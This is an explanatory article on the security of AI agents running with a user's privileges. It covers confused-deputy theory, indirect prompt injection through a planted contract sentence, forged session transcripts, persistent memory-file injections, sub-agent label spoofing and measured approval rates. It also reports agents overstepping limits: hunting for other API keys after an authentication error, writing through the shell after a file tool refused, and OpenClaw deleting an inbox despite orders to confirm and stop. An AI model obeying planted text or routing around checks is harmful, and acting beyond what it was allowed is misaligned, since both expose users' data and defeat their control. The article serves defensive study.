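# AI agents that run with a user's privileges on personal devices, and how they enlarge the attack surface

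## User space, user privileges and how an agent differs from an ordinary application

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is a function that does something outside the model, such as reading a file, running a command, fetching a web page or sending a message. The model only produces text. A conventional program around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, finds and runs the tool calls in its output, and adds the results to the input for the next turn.

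Many AI agents now run on people's laptops and phones. Some edit code from a terminal, some work inside the browser, and others take instructions through a chat app or operate other apps on a phone. The operating system treats most of them like any other program the user has started, so they have access to the user's files, logins and network connection. They also read much text written by strangers, in web pages, e-mails and shared documents, and that text can influence how they use their access. This enlarges the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or extract data from it.

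Desktop programs have had free access to their users' files for decades, and people install them without much thought. Judging how much of the risk from agents is new requires a few ideas about permission that are much older than language models.

### Kernel, user space and accounts

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, storage and devices directly. Everything else, including the word processor, the browser and the agent, runs in user space. These programs must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to access a file or open a network connection.

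Hardware enforces the split between user space and the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version. The processor has a register that holds the range of memory open to the running program, and it checks every memory reference against that range. It also has a privileged state bit, which must be on for a program to change the range. Only the supervisor, the paper's term for what is now called the kernel, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

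The kernel decides which requests to grant, and on a desktop it mostly goes by the user account. Each file carries a list of the accounts that may read or change it. When Alice starts a program, it runs under her account and has her user privileges, meaning everything the operating system lets programs started by that account do. This arrangement was designed for computers shared by many people, who might pry into each other's work. A personal laptop usually has one user, so everything worth stealing is accessible to the same account.

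The designers of phone systems assumed that a program itself might be the attacker. On Android and iOS, each app has private storage that other apps cannot open, and it needs the user's consent to access the camera, contacts or location. Browsers also isolate websites under the same-origin policy, which stops one site from reading or changing another's content. Desktop systems have adopted some of these restrictions. For example, macOS asks the user before a program first reads the Documents folder. But a program that someone downloads and runs on a laptop can still normally access nearly everything its user can.

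Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permission that a program holds because of who started it, whether or not the task needs it. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists what this authority covers on an ordinary desktop: browser cookies, SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines), access tokens for online services, code repositories, personal files and a company's internal services.

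The opposite ideal is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Almost every program on a laptop breaks this rule, including a text editor that can read the browser's cookie file.

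### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes trouble even when no program is malicious. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a directory named SYSX, and the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record which language features people used. SYSX also held the billing records. The compiler could write debugging output to a file of the user's choosing, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

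The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found each inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse that one file, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it meant to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy pointed out that the code had been correct when it was written and became wrong when someone widened the compiler's permissions.

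Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. A user who wants debugging output in a certain file gives the compiler a capability for that file. Without a capability for the billing records, the user cannot make the compiler write to them just by supplying their name.

An agent that reads a web page may have access to the user's mailbox, which the page's author has no right to read. This exposes the agent to a confused deputy attack, in which a program is tricked into misusing its privileges. In its security architecture for Windows tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra functions, Microsoft describes planted text as a way to complete such an attack. It warns that with tools attached, an attacker could run code on the machine. The passage is quoted in *Security Like It's 1977*, from the code-security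 company Semgrep.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the remedy to coding agents that start helper agents. In its design, a helper receives cryptographically signed tokens whose conditions limit what it may do and for what purpose, and it does not automatically inherit its parent's rights. This would reduce the problem but not remove it. Hardy's compiler would have used whichever capability its code specified, but an agent that holds one capability for a document and another for the mailbox chooses between them based on what it has read, so the document itself can influence the choice.

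### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a trustworthy check on permissions would require. Anderson led the study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed that a malicious user might have a legitimate account and be able to write and run programs. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data, a device or another program against a table of what the user or program making the attempt is allowed to do.

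The panel attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must run on every access. A program that gets to skip it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined user programs to their own memory, but most of the supervisor code that handled their input and output ran with that check turned off. The supervisor itself could be treated as the monitor, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Today's kernels have millions of lines of code and are also too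 large to verify, though in practice they keep one account out of another's files fairly well.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the rule of checking every access complete mediation, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. When an agent opens a file, the kernel correctly identifies the source as the user's account. But the request does not show whether the user or text on a website prompted the agent to open the file, so even a perfect kernel could not distinguish the two cases.

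A developer can put rules into the text that the harness gives the model, such as never to send files to unknown addresses. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges such rules by Anderson's criteria and concludes that they meet none of them. A rule in the text cannot itself block a tool call, so if the model produces a forbidden one, the harness carries it out unless other code stops it. Other text in the same input can contradict the rule or explain it away. Nobody can test how a large model responds to every possible text.

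"Ring 0" in that title is the processor level at which the kernel runs; ordinary programs run at ring 3. The phrase could mislead, because a desktop agent is still a user-space program that the hardware holds to ring 3. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no less privileged level in which to confine untrusted text. The developer's rules, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, and whatever it outputs runs with all the user's privileges. Sandboxes and approval prompts, which ask the user before the agent acts, limit what the agent can do as a whole but do not separate privileges within it.

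### One hostile sentence, two programs

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the malicious text. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, both kinds arise when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The problem is older than agents, but a successful injection can make an agent take actions, whereas with a plain chatbot it mostly produced bad text.

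Suppose a user receives a contract from an unfamiliar company and saves it in a folder with her tax returns. Someone has used small, pale type in the contract to ask any AI assistant reading it to send the other files in the folder to an outside address.

She first opens the contract in a text editor. The editor requests the file from the kernel, which checks that her account may read it and loads the text into memory. The editor's code then draws the characters on the screen, breaks the lines and perhaps underlines a misspelling. It treats the hostile sentence exactly like the clause on late payment, because no part of the code processes what the sentence means. The programmers decided in advance what the editor does with the characters in a file, and they did not include sending mail in response to instructions in the text.

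Then she asks an agent to summarise the contract and note the deadlines:

1. The harness puts together the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and her request, and passes all of it to the model.
2. The model produces a tool call to read the contract. The harness makes the same request to the kernel as the editor did and gets the same answer.
3. The harness adds the whole text of the contract to the model's input, hostile sentence included.
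4. The model produces its next output from that combined input. It may well write the summary and ignore the sentence, or mention it as suspicious. It may also produce a tool call to list the folder, then calls to read the tax returns, then one to send them.
5. The harness carries out whatever calls it receives, unless a rule in its own code or an approval prompt stops it. The kernel sees her account reading her files and opening a network connection, and allows it.

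An attacker can misuse an agent by getting a sentence into a file that the agent will read. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and no program has to exceed its permissions.

How often step 4 goes wrong depends on the model and the wording. Developers train models to resist such text and to rank instructions by where they come from, and they add classifiers, smaller models that flag likely attacks. These measures make attacks succeed less often. But the Frontier Model Forum describes such classifiers as probabilistic and advises against relying on detection alone. It wants hard limits on tools and actions, enforced outside the agent's reasoning so that no text in the input can override them.

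Hostile documents can also attack editors. A flaw in the code that reads a file format can let a crafted file take over the program, and office documents can carry macros, small programs that run when the document opens. But a flaw is in a specific piece of code, which the maker can patch once someone finds it. Macros are stored in a separate part of the file, so the office program can refuse to run them and still show the text. The hostile sentence is part of the contract's text, and an agent has to take in the meaning of that text to summarise it.

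### "Every program has those rights already"

One objection is that the agent has no permission that the editor lacks, since the kernel handled their requests in the same way. Any program on that laptop could have read the folder and sent it away. Hardy noted in passing that anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, which is what makes Trojan horses possible. On this view, someone who accepts that risk from a text editor, a game and a printer utility has little reason to worry about one more program.

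This is correct about permissions, but it leaves out what determines how a program uses them. The editor's developers settled its behaviour before they shipped it. A user who trusts the developers, a signature or years of use without incident can extend that trust to the next document, because the same code will process it. An agent's developers wrote the harness and trained the model, but the sequence of tool calls is decided at run time and depends on the text that has reached the model by then. An e-mail can therefore lead the same signed, unchanged program to do something it has never done before. The user has to trust the developers and also, to some degree, everyone who can get text to the agent.

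The objection is stronger if the comparison is with a command shell or a browser instead of an editor, since their input also determines what they do. A shell runs any command it receives, but hardly anyone connects incoming mail to a shell, and an administrator who found such a setup would report it as a security hole. Browsers constantly run code from strangers, which is why their makers isolate each page. An agent with shell access and an inbox resembles the mail-to-shell setup, except that a model sits between the two and usually doesn't carry out malicious instructions.

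Anderson's panel judged that the computers of 1972 could be made secure for users with different security clearances if they offered only fixed queries or transactions, but that no one could certify them once users could write programs. A plain text editor is closer to a fixed-query system. Text that reaches an agent with a shell is more like a program, though an unreliable one, since its author cannot be sure that the agent will follow it.

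*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a December 2025 essay, argues that agents are users of a computer rather than applications on it. It reasons that people rarely give their full privileges even to other people they trust, so an agent should have its own account with a short list of permitted files, commands and network destinations. This is one of the ideas in operating-system sandboxes for agents. A separate account would let the kernel distinguish the agent's requests from its owner's, but the kernel still couldn't determine whether a given agent request originated with the owner or in a stranger's document.

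Huang and colleagues measured how much of a user's authority a typical task leaves unused. They did this to motivate TClone, their system for copying a live desktop so that an agent can work on the copy and the user can discard a bad result. They ran Agent S3, a research agent that operates graphical programs, on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 open-ended jobs in browsers, office programs, media players and developer tools. They compared the system calls and files that the agent used with those a human used for the same task, and with those available on an unrestricted machine. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls, about a hundred, and a share of the files that was orders of magnitude smaller.

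The human's footprint was also small, so the objection is right that the surplus comes from the way desktops grant permission. However, the numbers come from short, self-contained benchmark tasks, and a person needs more access over a month than any one task requires. For data theft, the file count matters more than the system call count, because opening files and using the network are among the most common things programs do. A process restricted to the quarter of system calls that browsing or coding requires could presumably still read an SSH key and send it off, if it could reach the key. Human use also does not fully predict what an agent needs. Huang and colleagues found that agents call Python scripts and automation tools that people never touch directly, and that jobs such as installing packages require irregular access across the file system.

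### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Broad but unused privileges do not by themselves cause data loss. In a June 2025 blog post, Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, wrote that a system is open to theft of private data if it combines access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

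The Frontier Model Forum applies the same test to an e-mail agent. In its example, a message from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it. The attack works because the agent reads mail from strangers, can access the rest of the inbox and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. The agent could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, and most people want an assistant specifically for the mail they did not expect.

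An agent that fetches web pages can leak data by requesting an address that contains it, since the server records the addresses requested. So an agent that can load links may still meet Willison's third condition, a way to send data out, even if it has no mail tool and no permission to post anywhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes a countermeasure under which agents do not automatically fetch addresses missing from a public index, because an attacker would have to make up a new address to carry the secret.

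On a personal device, an agent tends to meet all three conditions for leaking data as soon as it starts. The user's account supplies the private data and the network connection, and almost any useful task supplies text written by someone else. Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and the three conditions concern only release. An agent without network access can still follow a planted instruction to delete or overwrite files, because that requires only untrusted content and permission to write.

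Connecting one more tool to an agent can add several routes of attack. Suppose an agent reads text from 4 sources: web pages, e-mails, downloaded files and chat messages. It can also send e-mail, request web addresses and upload code to a shared repository. Hostile text from any source could in principle lead to any of these 3 actions, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 routes from an attacker's text to an effect outside the device. If the user then connects a shared calendar, the agent can read invitations from strangers and send its own, with text in the description field. This adds a fifth source and a fourth action, which raises the number of routes by 8, to 5 × 4 = 20.

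If the user had installed separate conventional programs for these jobs, the count would have risen from 7 interfaces to 9. A calendar program has no path to the code repository unless a programmer builds one. In the agent, the same model handles every input and every action, so any input can influence any action, and the number of paths is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of actions. Adding the calendar also resembles the Tymshare accident on a small scale, because the mail and repository tools have not changed but can now be reached through the calendar.

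Not all 20 routes are exploitable. The model may ignore the planted text, an approval prompt may catch the action, and a tool that can write only to the user's own account can't send data to an attacker. The routes also differ in how useful they are to an attacker, since a web page can reach thousands of agents at once, while a chat message usually has to come from someone the user knows. The count is an upper bound on the combinations someone would have to consider before calling the agent safe.

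## Coding agents in the terminal: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are coding agents made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ("CLI" stands for command-line interface.) A developer starts one in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and describes a job, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language. The agent reads the project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

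A coding agent can run commands, and it reads text written by strangers, including bug reports, documentation, error messages and library source code.

### What the agent can reach

The shell is the agent's most powerful tool, because a shell command can do almost anything the user can. It can open files outside the project folder and contact any server that the laptop can, including internal hosts, which are machines reachable only from a company's own network.

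Many developers keep API keys, the secret strings that identify them to online services, in environment variables. These are named values that a program receives when it starts and passes on to the programs it launches. Li and colleagues point out that a coding agent therefore passes the keys to every command, tool server and sub-agent it starts. A sub-agent is a second model loop that takes on part of a job and reports back.

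Coding agents also save text for later use. They keep notes in memory files, record each session in a transcript so the user can resume it, and read settings files when they start.

This access can cause trouble without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. One agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys to use. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, meaning the model took steps towards the user's goal that the user had not approved. Removing the access would be hard, though, because an agent that can't run tests or install a library is not much use for programming.

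### A checklist from operating-system textbooks

The claim that an agent has no less privileged level for untrusted text is one entry in a much longer comparison. Li and colleagues went through standard operating-system textbooks and listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, from process control and file permissions to clocks and software packages. They then looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents, using product documentation, source code and research papers. Since the list came from outside the field, it could include protections that nobody had thought to look for in an agent. (Pirch and colleagues had drawn a similar analogy, but left coding agents out.)

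Each mechanism received a verdict:

- **Isomorphic (11).** The mechanism works essentially as it does in an operating system. Reading a file is an example.
- **Degraded (26).** The function exists, but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that another route avoids. Li and colleagues consider this the most dangerous verdict, because the system looks protected.
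- **Missing (65).** They found no counterpart. No agent limits how much memory a task may use, for instance.
- **Mutated (14).** The mechanism behaves differently enough that the usual reasoning about it fails. Resuming a session restores its text, but not the programs that were running.
- **Novel (9).** Operating systems have nothing similar. The main example is tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, so that an agent stuck in a loop also runs up a bill.

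The first four groups add up to 116, and the nine novel mechanisms also carry one of the other labels. Of the 11 that carried over intact, 7 are functions and only 4 are protections. All four protections sit at the boundary between the agent and the computer. One is the hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

The figure of 65 needs some care because the list includes debuggers and crash reports, whose absence doesn't expose anyone's files. "Missing" also means missing from the agent itself, and the operating system still has accounts and memory protection. A text editor would probably also do badly on this checklist without anyone considering it a problem.

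Li and colleagues answer this with a test for when a program can fairly be compared to an operating system. The comparison is fair if the program shares the computer's resources among several activities, controls the interface through which those activities reach anything outside, and keeps state that affects later sessions. A coding agent with sub-agents, tools and memory files does all of this, whereas an editor mostly doesn't. This justifies asking whether the agent has an operating system's protections, but it doesn't show that each missing one matters equally.

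Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own analysis of the agents' documentation and design rather than on observation.

### The thirteen experiments

They tested another 25 mechanisms directly in thirteen experiments, using Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, with no route to the internet. All three programs used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, through a local relay. The runs were headless, meaning the starting command contained the task and nobody was present to answer questions.

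In a scripted run, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what the model does. In a real-model run, the model received a task and chose its own tool calls, which shows whether the action happens in practice. For the hostile contract described earlier, a scripted run would test only whether the harness carries out a call to send the tax returns, while a real-model run would also test whether the model makes that call.

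Li and colleagues ran each real-model test only five times per product. Even if something happens in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends down to 57%. They therefore report that no exception occurred, and do not claim that a result always holds.

They judged each result by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on the agent's report. This mattered because one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the program had refused. They also describe a false negative from their first forged session record, which all three programs ignored because it had the wrong format. Without a corrected version, they would have reported a protection that does not exist.

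The experiments show whether a boundary holds, but do not measure how often an attacker would succeed. Li and colleagues chose mechanisms they could test safely in a container, and favoured those that the documentation left unclear. The results cover three products, one model and particular versions, and may change with the next release.

Of the 25 tested mechanisms, 16 behaved as the documents had suggested, 7 needed a more precise description and 2 moved from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues say that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. That claim only just holds, because 2 changes in 25 is 8%, which would remove about 7 of the 65 missing mechanisms and leave 58, exactly half. It also treats the 25 hand-picked mechanisms as a random sample, which Li and colleagues say elsewhere they are not.

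### Checks that cover one tool

Each product has permission modes that determine what the agent may do without asking. Li and colleagues tested a default mode, an intermediate "edits" mode for file changes, and a bypass mode that switches off the approval prompts or the sandbox. In one experiment, the agent had to write a harmless marker file outside the project folder.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
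|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in default and edits modes | approval prompt | kernel sandbox | path check in the file tool |
| File tool in bypass mode | writes the file | writes the file | refuses |
| Shell command in bypass mode | writes the file | writes the file | writes the file |
| Agent can change its own settings file | in bypass mode | in bypass mode | in bypass and edits modes |

Gemini CLI's file tool has the strictest check here. It refused to write outside the folder even in bypass mode, and even when the path led there through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. But the check is part of the file tool's code, so it runs only when the agent uses that tool. In all five real-model runs, Gemini CLI's model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved in these runs; the model had a task to complete, and the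 shell allowed it to do so.

A check that can be bypassed this way fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every access. A kernel sandbox comes closer to meeting it, because the operating system attaches the restriction to a running program and to whatever that program starts. The restriction then applies whether a write comes from a file tool, a shell command or a Python script.

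Li and colleagues conclude that the products enforce boundaries per tool, not per process. The evidence supports this for bypass mode, but the claim is too broad for Codex CLI's default mode, where the sandbox held. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same default from OpenAI's side in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*: Codex can read files, edit within a specified folder and run local commands inside that boundary, and needs permission for anything else.

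The network tests had similar results. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have a tool for fetching web pages that checks which host the agent wants to contact. Codex CLI has no fetch tool, so its agent could only use the shell, which lacks this check in all three products. In scripted runs, a shell command reached an internal host under each of them. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in 5 of 5 runs and Gemini CLI's in 1 of 5, while Claude Code's never tried. The model was the same each time, so Li and colleagues suspect that the system prompts and the choice of tools caused the difference, but they did not separate the two.

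OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex runs with network access off by default, so the Codex result presumably applies to sessions where the user has enabled it.

The settings file can contain the rules meant to restrain the agent. Li and colleagues showed that the agents can write to this file, but did not test whether the products then apply the change.

### Stored text that returns as instructions

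A coding agent's input includes text from earlier sessions, and the harness has no reliable way to know who wrote it.

When a user resumes a session, the harness reads the transcript from disk and rebuilds the model's input from it. Li and colleagues added a fake user message to the transcript, in the transcript's own format. All three products loaded it as a user message in all 24 runs. They ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 runs that tested this, so they check a record's format but not its origin.

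Li and colleagues do not call this an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. That is partly reasonable, since someone who can edit those files could do plenty of other damage, for example by changing the commands that run whenever a terminal opens.

However, the agent itself has that write access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because it filters one feature of shell syntax. A hostile web page could in principle lead an agent to write a false record, and a resumed session would then present the page's text as the user's own words. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than tool output, so the text would gain authority. The experiments did not test whether a model would obey such a record.

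The same weakness makes the transcript poor evidence after an incident. It is the main account of what the agent did, and the agent can edit it. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a log outside the agent, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones.

An attacker does not need to forge memory files, because the products load them by design. In all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the start of the next session. A note in the user-level file appeared in every project, including unrelated ones. Deleting the file did not fully remove the note, since the transcript still held a copy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injection in such a file will reload each time the agent starts, and compares this to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer after breaking in.

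A project can also contain hostile settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's changes, and its settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran immediately. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying the processing of project settings until the user has answered.

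Some of the missing checks made no difference in runs with real models. Li and colleagues changed a file after the agent had read it but before it wrote the file back, to see whether the agent would overwrite the change. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool checks for such changes, but the change survived in all 99 valid runs with real models because the model reread the file or only added to the end. A false date in a note also affected none of 30 runs, because the agents looked up the date themselves. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

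These results weaken the most pessimistic reading of the 65 missing mechanisms, but they cover only one model on benign tasks. A model that usually rereads a file may not do so in a session where someone has planted text to change its behavior.

### Sub-agents and other programs' secrets

Dividing a job among sub-agents could reduce risk if each sub-agent got only the permissions it needed, following the principle of least privilege. A sub-agent that only reads web pages, for example, doesn't need permission to write files. But Li and colleagues found that sub-agents in all three products got the same permissions as their parent. They tested each product in each permission mode, and in all 45 runs the sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could.

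The sub-agent's report then goes back to the parent model under a label that identifies the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent put a false label in its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label could not pass as real. In Codex CLI the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The experiment did not measure whether a false label changes what the parent model does. Anthropic describes why it might: a sub-agent can shield its parent from raw web text by returning only the facts, but if the parent trusts the report more than it would trust a web page, an attacker who influences the sub-agent gains that trust too.

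Stopping an agent's background work was also unreliable. When a script used Claude Code's tool for stopping a task, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the program kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right program, and Gemini CLI had no tool for this.

The secrets test is the clearest example of ambient authority. In all three products, a command the agent ran could read the environment variables of another of the user's programs, including any keys in them. When asked to read such a secret, the real model printed it in 5 of 5 runs under Codex CLI and in 4 of 5 under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, but no code in the harness required that.

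Any program running under the same account already has this access, but in this case a request in plain language was enough to use it.

### How often people say yes

The barrier for Claude Code in the table's first row is a prompt to the user. The tests were headless, so they show that the prompt blocks an action when nobody answers, but not how users would answer.

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked for permission before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could judge a command. According to Anthropic, users had stopped paying close attention within weeks, and they approved roughly 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%.

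A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, which suggests that their attention varies. But they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to build something rather than because it is dangerous.

In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

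The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so developers protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts, so it had an interest in a low number. Still, the number is so low that the true one could be considerably higher and still be poor. Boredom can't fully explain the result, because even testers who had seen few prompts let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

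As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking them first. The rule often covered every command that starts Python, which allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data as well as a shell can. Trębacz and colleagues found rules of this kind among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

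Other users turn the permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The worst results in Li and colleagues' experiments come from this mode, so they are relevant to a large minority of sessions even though users have to choose the setting.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the general direction and step in when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is less suited to stopping theft, because sending off a key takes one command and interrupting afterwards is too late.

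Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow riskier actions. Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The table's results for Claude Code's default mode apply to the earlier default, in which the user decides.

### What sandboxing takes off the user's hands

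A sandbox makes most approval prompts unnecessary. If a command can't write outside the project or use the network, the harness can run it without asking. The user has to decide only when the agent tries to exceed those limits. According to OpenAI, the sandbox in Codex determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask.

Anthropic announced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025 (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The feature relies on restrictions built into macOS and Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic says that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%.

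Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. Anthropic measured something different, the fall in approval prompts after a change, but both results suggest that most of what a coding agent does fits inside a fairly tight boundary.

The remaining prompts are still a problem because they concern the actions with the most potential for harm, and neither company reports whether people judge prompts better when they see fewer of them. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that interruptions at the sandbox boundary can weaken security, because users who tire of approving ordinary network requests switch to Full Access, Codex's bypass mode, which has no sandbox.

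A sandbox can block the actions it covers even if nobody recognises the attack. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine task instructions. The prompt included a step to read the file that held the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic notes that the model had little reason to be suspicious, since the instructions came from the user. An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee who had just pasted them in. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

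Under the settings described above, Claude Code's built-in sandbox would have left the file readable, so its block on network access would have had to stop the theft. The sandbox also restricts some tools but not others, as Gemini CLI did when it checked its file tool but not its shell. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks still run directly on the computer. To restrict those too, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Even then, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read.

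## An always-on personal agent: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs continuously on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. Unlike a coding agent in a terminal, which usually works while a developer is at the computer, OpenClaw also starts working when a message arrives or a timer goes off, so it may act while its owner is out or asleep. TechSpot lists 29 chat channels and versions for Mac, Windows and Linux. The agent can browse the web, fill in forms, read and write files and run shell commands.

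Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published the software in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars, or users' bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was then the sixth most-starred project there, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

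OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. According to the project's announcement, the release had 933 contributors and included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted. Most of the security research on OpenClaw concerns earlier versions, so some of the details below may have changed.

### One job, step by step

OpenClaw includes a long-running program called the gateway, which connects the agent to the chat apps and checks who may talk to it. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, though users can choose one that runs locally. To be useful, the agent needs an API key for the model, logins for its owner's accounts and access to local files. It keeps its notes, personality and owner's preferences in text files, and the harness copies text from these files into the model's input.

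The announcement of version 2.0 gives a modest example of a job. The agent watches a parent's inbox for e-mails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important comes in, such as homework that is due. Pirch and colleagues describe the general loop behind such a job. For the school e-mails it would run roughly like this:

1. An event wakes the agent. If the event is a chat message, the gateway checks the sender, for example against a list of approved accounts. Here the event is a timer, so there is no sender to check.
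2. The harness assembles the model's input from the identity files, the memory, recent chat history and descriptions of the installed tools and skills. Strangers may already have written some of this. A skill's author wrote its description, and a memory note may repeat a sentence from a web page that the agent read last week.
3. The model calls a tool to read the inbox. This brings every new e-mail into its input, whether the e-mail comes from the school or from anyone else who knows the address.
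4. The model calls more tools until it signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its limit. A sentence planted in one of the e-mails can influence any of these calls.
5. The gateway delivers the answer on Telegram. The calls and results from the earlier steps stay in the transcript, and how much of that the owner sees depends on the chat app and the settings.

The gateway checks only people who write to the agent directly, so it doesn't screen the e-mails in step 3, which the agent fetches itself. Each chat app that the owner connects can also bring text in and send text out, so it adds to both the inputs and the actions in the multiplication described earlier.

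Working through a chat app also makes the agent harder to stop. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting the messages in the inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved. Her request for confirmation was only text in the model's input, which the model could fail to follow.

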